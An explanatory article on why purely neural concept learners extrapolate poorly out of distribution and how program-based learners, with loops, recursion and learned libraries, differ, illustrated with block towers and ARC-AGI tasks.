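# Why purely neural concept learners fail to extrapolate out of distribution, and how program-based learners differ

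## What are neural and program-based concept learners, and what counts as extrapolation?

A concept learner is a computer system that infers a general idea from a few examples and applies it to new cases. The idea might be a shape made of blocks or a rule for recolouring a grid. Some concept learners are neural networks, which store everything they learn in numerical weights. Others learn a short computer program and run it to produce the answer. Researchers compare the two because they can behave very differently when new cases don't resemble the examples, for instance when the new cases are larger or combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way.

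A person shows a robot arm how to build towers of three, four and five blocks, each time with a short instruction in words, and then asks for a tower of seven. Most people would call that the same task with two more blocks, but whether it is the same task for the robot depends on what its software stored from the examples. Kalithasan, Sachdeva and colleagues (2024) tested concepts of this sort in *Sketch-Plan-Generalize*, from towers and rows to staircases and pyramids.

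### What each kind of learner stores

A purely neural learner maps inputs to outputs using only trained weights. One example is *StructDiffusion* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2022), which arranges objects on a table. Encoder networks turn a partial 3D scan of each object and the words of an instruction into lists of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then relates the objects and words to one another and predicts a target position and orientation for every object. It does this by diffusion, starting from random placements and refining them all together over many steps. Another trained network scores the finished arrangements so that the system can discard those in which, say, two objects collide.

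Such a system stores what it has learned about towers in its weights. It contains no rule of the form "put the next block on the last one" and no counter for the height. The network accepts scenes with different numbers of objects, so it can take seven blocks, but it has to position them using weights trained to give good positions for three, four or five.

In a program-based learner, the result of learning is code. The programs of Kalithasan and colleagues steer a "head", a box-shaped region of space that marks where the next block goes. In plain words, the tower program is:

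```
tower of height n:
    repeat n times:
        place a block at the head
        move the head up
```

The program takes the tower's height as an argument, so it builds a tower of five or seven by running the same two lines five or seven times. The learner also keeps finished programs in a library, so a staircase program can call the tower program with heights one, two, three and so on.

The code can include neural networks. In this system, "move the head up" is a trained network that takes the current head and a direction and predicts the new location. *Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025) defines a concept as a combination of parameters, a program and neural networks. Its concept "orange" takes one object and runs a filter operation, which compares a learned vector for "orange" with the network's representation of the object. The similarity determines whether the object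 counts as orange. The program specifies how the parts fit together, and the networks connect those parts to the camera input.

Programs like these are written in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language with operations chosen for one kind of task. The block-building DSL has commands for moving the head, storing and restoring its position, and placing an object, along with ordinary loops. Chaudhuri points out in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* that people can build their knowledge of a task into the language, which makes the DSL a source of inductive bias (whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well).

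A primitive is a basic operation of the DSL that programs call as a single unit. A programmer can write it by hand, as with the command that stores the head's position, or it can come from earlier training, as with the network that moves the head. Kalithasan and colleagues trained that network on 5,000 builds with step-by-step instructions before giving the learner its first tower concept.

Much of the work that doesn't involve blocks uses ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that François Chollet started in 2019. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically two to five according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). One unstated rule turns each input grid into its output grid, and the solver must produce the output for a new input. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Every task follows a different rule so that nobody should be able to prepare for a particular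 task, an aim described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained neural networks of the same architecture, on the same problems, to solve such tasks in two ways, which they call transduction and induction. In transduction, the network predicts the output grid directly. In induction, the network writes a program that reproduces the example pairs, and the computer runs that program on the new input. Transduction is purely neural learning. Induction counts as program-based, even though a neural network writes the program, because the answer comes from running it.

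### Inside and outside the training distribution

Researchers usually test a learner on examples held back from training. The test is in-distribution if these examples come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the training data. For the robot, that means new towers of three, four and five blocks. A test is out of distribution if its examples come from a different distribution, which covers two quite different situations.

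Suppose the training towers are split equally among three heights, one of which is five blocks. If nine out of ten test towers have five blocks, the test is strictly out of distribution, but only the proportions have changed. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts from real applications, calls this subpopulation shift. It treats the data as a mixture of weighted domains, and in a subpopulation shift the test uses the training domains with new weights. The learner may still do badly on domains that were rare in training. A tower of seven blocks, by contrast, had zero weight in training, so reweighting the training data cannot produce an example of one. *WILDS* uses the term domain generalization for tests on domains that were absent from training. It also acknowledges that the boundary between the two kinds of shift is not sharp, since a domain can appear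 in training at a very low frequency.

Extrapolation, in the sense that matters for concept learners, is prediction on cases outside the range or set of structures that training covered. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, give the formal version. Let $D$ be the support of the training distribution, roughly the set of inputs that it can produce, and let $X$ be the larger set of inputs on which the learner has to work. The extrapolation error is the average loss on inputs that lie in $X$ but not in $D$:

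$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), g(x))]$$

Here $f$ is the trained model, $g$ the true function, $\ell$ the loss, and $P$ a distribution over the inputs outside $D$.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses a rival definition, which counts a case as extrapolation whenever it falls outside the convex hull of the training set, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. In high dimensions, nearly every new point does. The paper cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball: as the number of dimensions $d$ grows, a new point lands inside the hull only if there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ training points. At 100 dimensions, that is about eleven trillion. By this standard, even a new photograph of a three-block tower is extrapolation, and the paper concludes that almost every success of modern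 machine learning is too.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the activity of a network's last hidden layer occupies a space of few dimensions, where most test points do lie within the hull of the training points. Bonnasse-Gahot also doubted that hull membership is the relevant criterion.

The two definitions can disagree in either direction, and Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) note in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* that they are not completely compatible. If the training towers are only three or five blocks high, a height of four lies within the hull of the training heights but outside their support. The support definition is more useful for comparing concept learners because it separates the seven-block tower from the new photograph. The hull definition, applied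 to pixels, classifies both the same way.

Even the support is hard to determine for language models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that these models are trained in several stages, each with its own data, so an input can be typical of one stage's data but outside another's. Developers often do not disclose the data for the first and largest stage. A language model given three demonstrations of a tower was almost certainly trained on text about towers, and nobody outside the developer can check how much.

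### Four ways in which a new case can differ

In a size shift, the concept stays the same but the instance is larger or longer than any in training, as with the seven-block tower. On ARC-AGI, the instance could be a bigger grid, and for a learner that processes text, it could be a longer string.

In a composition shift, the test combines familiar parts in new ways. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) describes a well-known example, CLEVR-CoGenT, which uses pictures of simple solids. In training, cubes are gray, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. The test swaps the two sets of colors, so the learner sees red cubes for the first time, though it has already seen many cubes and many red objects. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) states the condition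 for sequences of known operations, where training covers some sequences and the test uses only those left out of training.

Pruthi and colleagues also found a problem with that condition, because a new sequence can compute a function the learner has already seen. For example, moving the head up and then right leaves it in the same place as moving it right and then up, so a learner trained on one order has in effect already been trained on the other. They therefore want a combination in a benchmark to count as unseen only if its overall behaviour is new.

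A test that introduces new parts is not compositional. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) illustrates the difference with strings of letters. For a model trained on APPL, PALP rearranges known letters, while APPY contains a new one. Researchers use "compositional" in different ways, though. Mao and colleagues count scenes with more objects as one level of compositional generalization, which would make the seven-block tower compositional too. Wang and colleagues use "compositional shift" for a case that differs from training in several ways at once.

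Renaming concepts can also create a shift. Kalithasan and colleagues kept their structures the same but reversed the labels, so that "tower" became "rewot". The learner still gets demonstrations of a rewot, so the demonstrations need not differ from the later test. The shift is between the new task and what a pre-trained language model learned earlier. A model that uses the demonstrations should build a rewot as well as it builds a tower, while one that relied on the word's meaning can no longer do so. A network trained from scratch never had that meaning to rely on, because "tower" was already an arbitrary label.

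When only appearance changes, structure and name stay the same. For example, the robot has practised on red and green blocks and now has to build a three-block tower from chocolate-coloured ones. Liu and colleagues designed their system for this kind of change, with objects of unfamiliar shape. A program has no obvious advantage here, because the difficulty is recognising the blocks, and hybrid learners also use a neural network for that.

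A single test can combine several kinds of extrapolation. A seven-block rewot in chocolate differs from training in three ways, and a low score on it would not show which difference caused the errors.

### How to read the scores

Accuracy is the share of test cases that the learner gets right, and what counts as right depends on the test. On ARC-AGI, a predicted grid is right only if every cell matches the correct grid, as *MADIL* (2025), a paper on program search for these tasks, explains.

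Program accuracy is the share of concepts for which the learned program is judged correct. Kalithasan and colleagues had people judge each program correct or incorrect. The measure does not apply to a purely neural learner, which has no program to inspect.

Intersection over union (IoU) is a measure that works for both. It is the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, and it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If the robot places a square block with sides of length 1 a distance d too far to the side, with d no greater than 1, the predicted and correct squares overlap in a strip of area 1 − d. Together they cover 2 − (1 − d) = 1 + d, so the IoU is (1 − d)/(1 + d). An error of a tenth of a block gives an IoU of 0.82, and an error of half a block gives 1/3. Kalithasan and colleagues compute a 2D version that leaves out depth,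 so it can miss a block placed at the wrong distance from the camera. They also report a squared error that includes depth.

Researchers often compare learners across a distribution shift by their relative drop, which is the fall in score from the in-distribution test to the out-of-distribution test, divided by the in-distribution score. For example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.60 is a relative drop of 0.20/0.80, or 25%.

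How well a learner appears to extrapolate depends on the score used. For example, a tower program could be exactly right while its trained "move up" step drifts sideways by a tenth of a block each time. In a tower of three, the blocks would be 0, 0.1 and 0.2 of a block out of place, and their average IoU would be 0.83. In a tower of seven, the top block would be 0.6 out of place and the average would be 0.58. Program accuracy would stay at 100%, but IoU would fall by 30% in relative terms.

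A relative drop also means little without the absolute scores. A learner that scores 0.20 on both tests has a relative drop of zero but builds hardly anything correctly. One that falls from 0.90 to 0.63 has a larger relative drop (30%) than the one that fell from 0.80 to 0.60, but still does better on the new cases. Koh and colleagues ask developers to report both scores because a method may improve the out-of-distribution score by making the model better everywhere, without making it less sensitive to the shift.

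The gap between the two scores may not be due to the shift alone. Seven-block towers could be harder to build than four-block towers even for a learner that had practised on both. Koh and colleagues deal with this by training a second model on data that includes some from the test distribution, then running both models on the same test cases. For the robot, that would mean training a second learner on a set that included some seven-block towers. If it built new seven-block towers well and the original learner did not, the difficulty of tall towers could not explain the difference.

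## Why do neural networks go wrong outside their training range?

Suppose a network learns to predict a tower's height from its number of blocks, $n$, using examples with three, four and five blocks. The formulas $n$ and $n + (n-3)(n-4)(n-5)$ both fit these examples, because the added product is zero at 3, 4 and 5. For a tower of seven blocks, the first formula gives 7 and the second gives 31.

Training only reduces the error on the examples, and both formulas already have zero error, so the training error alone can't determine what the network predicts for seven blocks. That prediction also depends on the network's architecture and on which of the many fitting functions the training procedure reaches. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a network can have many weight settings with the lowest possible training error and no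 limit on how large their outputs get on other inputs.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Xu and colleagues analyzed what a simple network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) with ReLU units, learns from training. Each ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Along a straight path away from the origin, the weighted sum changes at a steady rate, so in a network with one layer of these units, each unit switches on or off at most once. After the last switch, every unit contributes either a straight line or nothing, so the network's output is also a straight line.

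This argument leaves open where the last switch happens, which could be far beyond any test case. Xu and colleagues proved how fast the network straightens out. Take a direction $v$, go out to the point $x_0 = tv$, and compare the output there with the output a step $h$ further on. As $t$ grows,

$$\frac{f(x_0 + hv) - f(x_0)}{h} \to \beta_v$$

where $\beta_v$ is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between the two sides shrinks at a rate of $1/t$.

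The theorem assumes squared error, two layers of weights and an idealisation called the neural tangent kernel regime. In this regime the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights with a particular scaling, and learns by gradient descent in infinitesimal steps. Of all the functions that fit the data, training selects the one with the smallest norm (roughly, the smallest coefficients) in a feature space that depends on the architecture. Wu and colleagues later extended the theorem to deeper networks.

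Real networks have finite width and are trained in finite steps, so Xu and colleagues also tested the result experimentally. They trained MLPs in more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. For each one, they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded about 100 predictions along each direction from the edge of the training data outwards, and fitted a straight line to them. In over 96% of cases, the line had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means a perfect fit. Most of these networks' predictions became linear almost immediately outside the training data.

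In an idealised case, a network fits $y = x^2$ perfectly on the interval from 0 to 1, then continues in a straight line with the slope it had at $x = 1$. That slope is 2, so the network follows the tangent $2x - 1$. At $x = 3$ it predicts 5, but the right answer is 9. The error past the edge is $(x-1)^2$, which is only 0.01 at $x = 1.1$, so a test just outside the training range could easily miss the problem.

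In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted neural networks to $x^2$ between −3 and 3, and found that the kind of error outside that range depended on the kind of unit. ReLU networks continue roughly along the slope they have at the edge of the range. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off in both directions, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, which are common in transformers, each flatten on one side only, and the GELU network grew on both sides because it contained units facing each way. It grew in a straight line, reaching about 1,100 at $x = 200$, where the true value is 40,000.

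Linear growth has exceptions. In *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kim (2025) derives quadratic behaviour for test points very close to the origin. Wu and colleagues proved that networks that multiply units together can follow polynomials. A more common exception is layer norm, which rescales a layer's activity to a fixed mean and spread. Ziomek and colleagues proved that a single layer norm anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its expected output bounded, however far the input is from the training data.

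They also trained small networks on real proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones. Without layer norm, R² fell from 0.58 on the small proteins to 0.31 on the large ones, a relative drop of 47%. Networks with layer norm before every hidden layer, which are bounded, made fewer extreme predictions, but their R² still fell from 0.60 to 0.50, or 17%.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports a similar pattern in practice, with predictions often drifting towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. This constant is close to the best single guess for all inputs. It is no better than a straight line if the right answer keeps changing. Rocha and colleagues consider a constant more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than a very large one.

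### When a network gets it right

Continuing in a straight line is correct when the target is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that a ReLU network in the same idealised regime converges to a linear target everywhere if it has enough data and the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. In experiments, they broke the condition on directions by holding one input at 0.1 throughout training or by letting some inputs take only positive values. The networks often extrapolated badly even though the target was still linear.

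A ReLU network can also extrapolate some targets with corners. It can extrapolate the absolute value $|x|$ almost without error, because $|x|$ consists of two straight pieces. Rocha and colleagues add that the training data must include every corner. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the training data contain only three of them, it will not produce the other forty-seven.

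Few interesting concepts are linear, yet some networks extrapolate on harder problems. Xu and colleagues explain this using graph neural networks. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as towns and the roads between them. The network stores a list of numbers for each node. A small MLP computes messages from the node's neighbours, and the network combines these messages to update the list. The network uses the same MLP for every node, so it can run on a graph of any size.

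Take the problem of finding the shortest route between two nodes. The standard Bellman–Ford algorithm repeats one update:

$$d_k(u) = \min_v \,[\,d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\,]$$

Here $d_k(u)$ is the shortest distance to node $u$ in at most $k$ steps, and $w(v,u)$ is the length of the edge from $v$ to $u$. If the network combines messages by taking their minimum, the MLP only has to learn the addition inside the brackets, which is linear. If the network adds the messages up, as many graph networks do, the MLP also has to learn the minimum, which is not linear.

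Xu and colleagues trained both versions on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes and tested them on graphs of 50 to 70. The version with the minimum extrapolated much better. When the task was to find the largest number of edges at any node, networks trained on graphs of 20 to 30 nodes extrapolated to graphs of 50 to 100 if their last step took a maximum, but not if it took a sum. The choice made less difference within the training range, so an in-distribution test would be a poor guide to which network to use on larger graphs.

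From this they propose that a network can extrapolate if its designer builds in the nonlinear steps of the right algorithm and leaves only nearly linear ones to training. They proved this for a simplified version of the largest-number-of-edges problem, with one layer and identical nodes. The proof requires varied training graphs, so it doesn't apply if, for example, all of them are rings, where every node has two edges. The support is experimental for shortest routes and for predicting the motion of stars.

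Someone who knew the algorithm built the minimum operation into the successful network. The operation works much like a primitive in a DSL, and Xu and colleagues describe neurosymbolic programs as going further in this direction, with a whole library of such operations.

### Positions that training never reached

When a concept grows, a learner usually has to handle more items, not just larger numbers. In most recent work on this, a transformer trains on short sequences, such as strings or sums, and then has to handle longer ones. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the behaviour of small transformers and large language models with seven theories of what transformers can do. None of the theories explained all the successes and failures. Several mechanisms seem to be involved, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

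The best understood cause is how transformers represent position. A transformer processes all the items in a sequence at once, so it needs a signal for their order. In the simplest scheme, each position has its own list of trained numbers. If the longest training sequence has 16 items, training never adjusts the numbers for position 17.

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) proved in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* that these unused numbers stay at their random starting values or shrink towards zero, depending on the training settings. Either way, they contain no information about the task. A one-layer network trained on a very easy problem, copying the second-to-last item, was always right on sequences of 8 to 16 items, the lengths used in training. On longer sequences its accuracy was about 7%, when guessing would give 5%. Its attention had settled on a fixed place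 within the trained range and did not move with the target.

Rotary encoding, a popular alternative, makes a pair of items interact according to the distance between them. Singh and colleagues proved that a rule such as "one item back" then carries over to any length, but accuracy still fell to 83% at 48 items. The attention weights add up to one, so the correct item's share shrinks as the sequence gets longer. The formula they fitted to their measurements gives a share of $1/(0.82 + 0.022(L-1))$ for a sequence of $L$ items, which is 87% at 16 items and 54% at 48.

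Rotary encoding works less well on harder tasks. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) describes its length generalisation as poor, and Altabaa and colleagues found that different tasks need different encodings. There is good evidence that positions unseen in training cause part of the problem, because training a network on a wider range of position values helps. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) did this with randomly chosen positions, and *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) used random fractional positions.

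The proof about unused numbers applies to more than text. If a block-building network had separate weights for each block slot and never saw more than five blocks during training, its weights for the sixth and seventh would be just as uninformative.

Recurrent networks read one item at a time and keep a running internal state, so they need no table of positions, but they still often fail on long inputs. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) hypothesises that long inputs push the state into regions it never reached during training. Models trained on longer sequences did generalise better, which fits this hypothesis.

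### No variable for size

The tower program receives the height as a number, but a purely neural learner has no variable for size unless its designer supplies one, and attention is poorly suited to creating one. A transformer that attends equally to all items computes the fraction of them that have some property, not the number. The fraction is enough to decide whether most of the blocks are red, and Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers learn such majority tasks and still solve them on longer inputs.

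A transformer that spreads its attention evenly over $n$ items gives one marked item a share of $1/n$, from which it can recover the count. This share falls by 0.05 when the number of items rises from four to five, but by only 0.0004 when it rises from 50 to 51. *TRA* (2025) discusses such an implicit counter in transformers without position encodings and reports that they failed to copy long sequences, apparently because the marked item's signal became too weak.

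Converting the share back into a count raises the straight-line problem again, because $n = 1/z$ is a curve in the share $z$. Suppose a network fits this curve perfectly for towers of three to five blocks, then follows the tangent at five blocks, $10 - 25z$, for taller towers. It would output 6.4 for a tower of seven blocks and 8.75 for a tower of twenty, and its output would stay below 10 however tall the tower was.

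Attention provably produces averages, and the experiments support the claim that the signal weakens. A missing size variable might explain why larger concept learners fail, but this is still a conjecture because they could build a counter in some other way.

### Shortcuts that fit the short examples

A learner can also pick up a rule that gives the right answers on the training cases for the wrong reason. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) examined the internals of transformers trained to link items to attributes such as colour. In all four training runs, the text-only models learned a rule based on an item's position in the sequence. The paper also cites earlier evidence that adding a few longer training examples can greatly improve extrapolation, as one would expect if short examples do not penalise this shortcut.

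For example, the rule "every bracket has a partner" and the narrower rule "every bracket has a partner, and brackets never nest more than four deep" agree on every string of up to nine characters, because five levels of nesting take at least ten. A learner that trains only on strings this short has no evidence for either rule over the other, however many it trains on.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) examines how long training strings must be to exclude every wrong rule. It uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs translate into transformers. The paper assumes an ideal learner that sees all strings up to some length, makes no mistakes on them, and can only use programs up to a given size. For programs that correspond to two or more transformer layers, it proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the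 size limit, because the required length grows faster than any computable function.

The result is better for transformers with fixed numerical precision, which is what real computers run. For these, a length exponential in the size of the program is sufficient. In the worst case the learner needs a string that long, though simple rules may need much shorter ones. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved for some small transformers that generalisation occurs once the network's behaviour on short sequences can reproduce its behaviour on long ones.

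These worst-case theorems are about which examples are enough, and they do not show that a given network has learned a shortcut. Yang and colleagues' theorem also covers a learner that searches for C-RASP programs directly, so writing the answer as a program does not by itself remove the ambiguity.

In practice the results are mixed. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) claims that models collapse completely on addition as soon as the numbers are longer than in training. Yang and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters failed on 20-digit sums after training on 15 digits. But in the same experiments, models generalised from 30 digits to 60, so "completely" is too strong. Still, *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that large increases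 in length remain difficult to achieve reliably.

### Errors that compound

Larger structures also give a learner more chances to make a mistake. A staircase with columns of one, two, three and more blocks needs $n(n+1)/2$ blocks for $n$ steps, so five steps take 15 blocks and seven take 28. Suppose the robot places each block correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, and one bad placement ruins the staircase. Its success rates are then

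$$0.97^{15} \approx 0.63 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.97^{28} \approx 0.43$$

That is a relative drop of about a third, even though the robot is as reliable on the 28th block as on the first. Practice on seven-step staircases would help only if it raised the 97%.

The calculation is exact if errors are independent and equally likely at every step, but real errors may not be. The robot will do better than calculated if it can notice and correct a crooked block, and worse if each mistake makes the next more likely. If its success rate per block is 97% for the first 15 blocks and 95% for the other 13, it completes the seven-step staircase only 33% of the time.

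*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) found signs of this in looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. On tasks that required following chains of links through a knowledge graph, the models' internal states became less reliable over very long runs, and the models showed little ability to recover. This evidence is experimental and concerns these particular models.

A program that calls imperfect operations has the same problem. In the system of Kalithasan and colleagues, a trained network moves the head to the place for the next block. If the move and placement for each block succeeded 97% of the time, the staircase program would also finish 63% of five-step staircases and 43% of seven-step ones. Rocha and colleagues state the general rule for hybrid systems that an output inherits the limits of every fitted component used to compute it.

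A correct program guarantees a plan with exactly 28 blocks in the right order, and no untrained position or shortcut affects when the program stops. Whether the rate per block stays at 97% depends on the network that moves the head, and a seventh step may require that network to move the head higher than any position in its training data.

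## What assumptions does a program build into learning?

A correct tower program always stops at the right height, but a learner first has to pick it from all the programs that fit the same demonstrations. The formula $n + (n-3)(n-4)(n-5)$ is also a program, and it is right for three, four and five blocks. Most program-based learners choose among such candidates by assuming that shorter programs are more probable.

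Bayes' rule turns this assumption into a calculation:

$$P(H \mid D) \propto P(D \mid H)\,P(H)$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $H$ is a candidate program. The likelihood $P(D \mid H)$ is the probability that the program would produce those demonstrations. For a program without random steps, it is 1 if the program reproduces them exactly and 0 if it doesn't. The prior $P(H)$ is the program's probability before the learner sees any demonstrations, and the posterior $P(H \mid D)$ is its probability afterwards. If several programs reproduce the demonstrations exactly, only the prior can make one more probable than another.

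Taking logarithms gives the same rule in terms of description length:

$$-\log_2 P(H \mid D) = -\log_2 P(D \mid H) - \log_2 P(H) + \text{constant}$$

The terms on the right are lengths in bits. The prior term is the length of the program in a suitable code, and the likelihood term is the length of the corrections that would turn the program's output into the actual data. The most probable program therefore gives the shortest total description. Extra code makes a program more probable only if it saves more bits in corrections than it adds.

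*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) applies this principle to ARC-AGI without a neural network. Its system, AlexNot, searches for the programs that best compress a task, using hand-written pattern-matchers for basic concepts. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Compression and search can therefore solve some unfamiliar puzzles, though AlexNot failed on most of them.

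### From all programs to handwritten characters

Ray Solomonoff proposed the most general version of the idea in 1964, and Leonid Levin later made it rigorous. Sterkenburg (2026) explains it in *Solomonoff induction* using a universal computer, which can run any program. If the computer's input is a stream of coin flips, a particular 10-bit program comes up about once in a thousand tries, and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million. The prior probability of a sequence is the chance that the computer prints it. To predict what comes next, Solomonoff's method combines the predictions of all programs that fit the sequence so far, giving short programs most of the weight.

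No real machine can do this calculation. Sterkenburg traces the difficulty to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, it is possible to compute a sequence in which each bit is one the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence, even though a program generates it. Every working program-based learner therefore fails on some sequence that a program can generate.

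Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum applied Bayesian program learning to handwritten characters in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). Their programs draw a character stroke by stroke, building each stroke from smaller pen movements and specifying how the strokes connect. Given one image, the learner infers which programs probably produced it, then uses them to recognise or draw more examples of that character. The learner estimates from other alphabets which pen movements and arrangements are common, so its prior over programs reflects earlier experience as well as program length. Kalithasan and colleagues cite this work for the Bayesian formula, which they apply to block structures with a milder penalty on length.

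### A list or a loop

There are two obvious ways to write a program for the tower. One is to list every action in order: place, up, place, up, place. For $n$ blocks, the list contains $n$ placements and $n-1$ moves, or $2n-1$ calls. The other is the loop "repeat height: place, up", which has four symbols whatever the height. The loop ends with an unnecessary move, but this places no extra block.

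Suppose the language has eight symbols, so that each one costs three bits, and the prior probability of a program halves with every bit. The odds after a single demonstration then depend on the tower's height:

| Blocks in the demonstration | List | Loop | Odds, loop to list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 bits | 12 bits | 1 to 8 |
| 3 | 15 bits | 12 bits | 8 to 1 |
| 4 | 21 bits | 12 bits | 512 to 1 |
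| 5 | 27 bits | 12 bits | 32,768 to 1 |

One demonstration with three blocks gives little reason to prefer either program. Both reproduce it exactly, so the loop is favored only because it is one symbol shorter. If the language also needed a symbol to mark the end of a loop, both programs would take 15 bits and the odds would be even.

More demonstrations help because one list can't reproduce them all. A program that stored separate lists for three, four and five blocks would need 5 + 7 + 9 = 21 calls, or 63 bits, plus some code to choose between them. The loop still needs only 12 bits. That 51-bit difference makes the odds more than two quadrillion to one in favor of the loop.

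To reach seven blocks, the five-block list would need four more calls, which no demonstration has supplied. The loop needs only a new value for "height". The networks in the previous section had separate weights for each position, and those for unseen positions stayed untrained. The loop has no instruction or parameter specific to the seventh block, so it has nothing extra to learn for that block. Chaudhuri says such programs generalise inductively "by construction".

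This works because the loop repeats the same operation at every step. It builds in the assumption that the seventh block can be added the same way as the second, which demonstrations that stop at five blocks cannot confirm.

### Variables, recursion and a growing library

The loop also needs a value for its variable, "height". In the system of Kalithasan and colleagues, a language model first turns an instruction such as "construct a tower of height three" into a call with "height" set to 3, so the learner doesn't have to discover that height is the quantity that varies. If it saw only the blocks, "repeat 3" would fit a three-block tower as well as "repeat height" and be just as short.

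A program can get the same result by calling itself, which is known as recursion. Kalithasan and colleagues define a tower this way. In slightly simplified form, a tower of $n$ blocks at position $p$ is

$$\text{tower}(n, p) = \text{tower}(n-1, p), \text{ then a block at } p + (n-1)d$$

where $d$ is the height of one block. A tower of seven is a tower of six with a block added at $p + 6d$, the tower of six is a tower of five with a block added at $p + 5d$, and so on down to a single block at $p$.

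A library of finished programs also makes later ones shorter. A literal list for a five-step staircase would need 15 placements and all the moves between them. With "tower" in the library, the program is a short loop that builds a tower of the next height and moves right.

Adding a function to the library also slightly lengthens programs that never use it. In the eight-symbol language, the tower loop takes four symbols and a call to it takes two, the name and the height. Each call saves two symbols, so two calls make up for the four symbols in the definition. But the language now has nine symbols, so specifying each symbol in any program takes about 3.17 bits instead of 3.

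*DreamCoder*, a system that Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) present in *DreamCoder*, makes this trade-off automatically. It works in cycles of three phases:

- In the waking phase, it searches for programs that solve its training tasks.
- In the abstraction phase, it rewrites these programs in many equivalent ways, looking for shared parts. It adds a part to the library if this shortens the library and the rewritten programs taken together.
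- In the dreaming phase, it trains a neural network to guide the search, using both solved tasks and new tasks made by running random programs from the library.

On tasks with lists of numbers, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then to find the largest element, then the $n$th largest. It could then sort a list by taking the $n$th largest element for each $n$. With its library of learned functions, the sorting program has five function calls, and the search found it in under ten minutes. In the original primitives, the program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than $10^{72}$ years. Search effort grows roughly as $\text{breadth}^{\text{depth}}$, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of plausible choices at each point. The library reduces depth but adds choices, and the neural network reduces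 the number of choices worth trying.

In another experiment, DreamCoder had to write programs that copied 107 block structures, half of which Ellis and colleagues held back for testing. It learned routines for arches, staircases and bridges, and solved nearly all the held-out tasks. The alternatives, which included versions of DreamCoder without library learning or the neural network, each solved at most 60%. The held-out structures came from the same collection as the training ones, so the result shows that the library helps with new tasks of a familiar kind, but the experiment did not test larger structures. Ellis and colleagues expect programs to "extrapolate rather than merely interpolate", but they present this as an intuition.

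### Does simplicity explain extrapolation?

A standard theorem seems to support this intuition, because it shows that a learner with few hypotheses to choose from needs few examples. Call a program bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. The chance that a particular bad program gets $m$ independent examples right is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If the learner has $|H|$ programs to choose from, the chance that any bad one survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

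$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

There are $2^{20}$ possible programs of 20 bits. For an error of at most 10% ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) with 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the formula gives $(13.86 + 3.00)/0.1$, or 169 examples. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) uses a bound of this form to explain why a learner that picks at random among functions that fit the data does worse when it can choose more complex functions.

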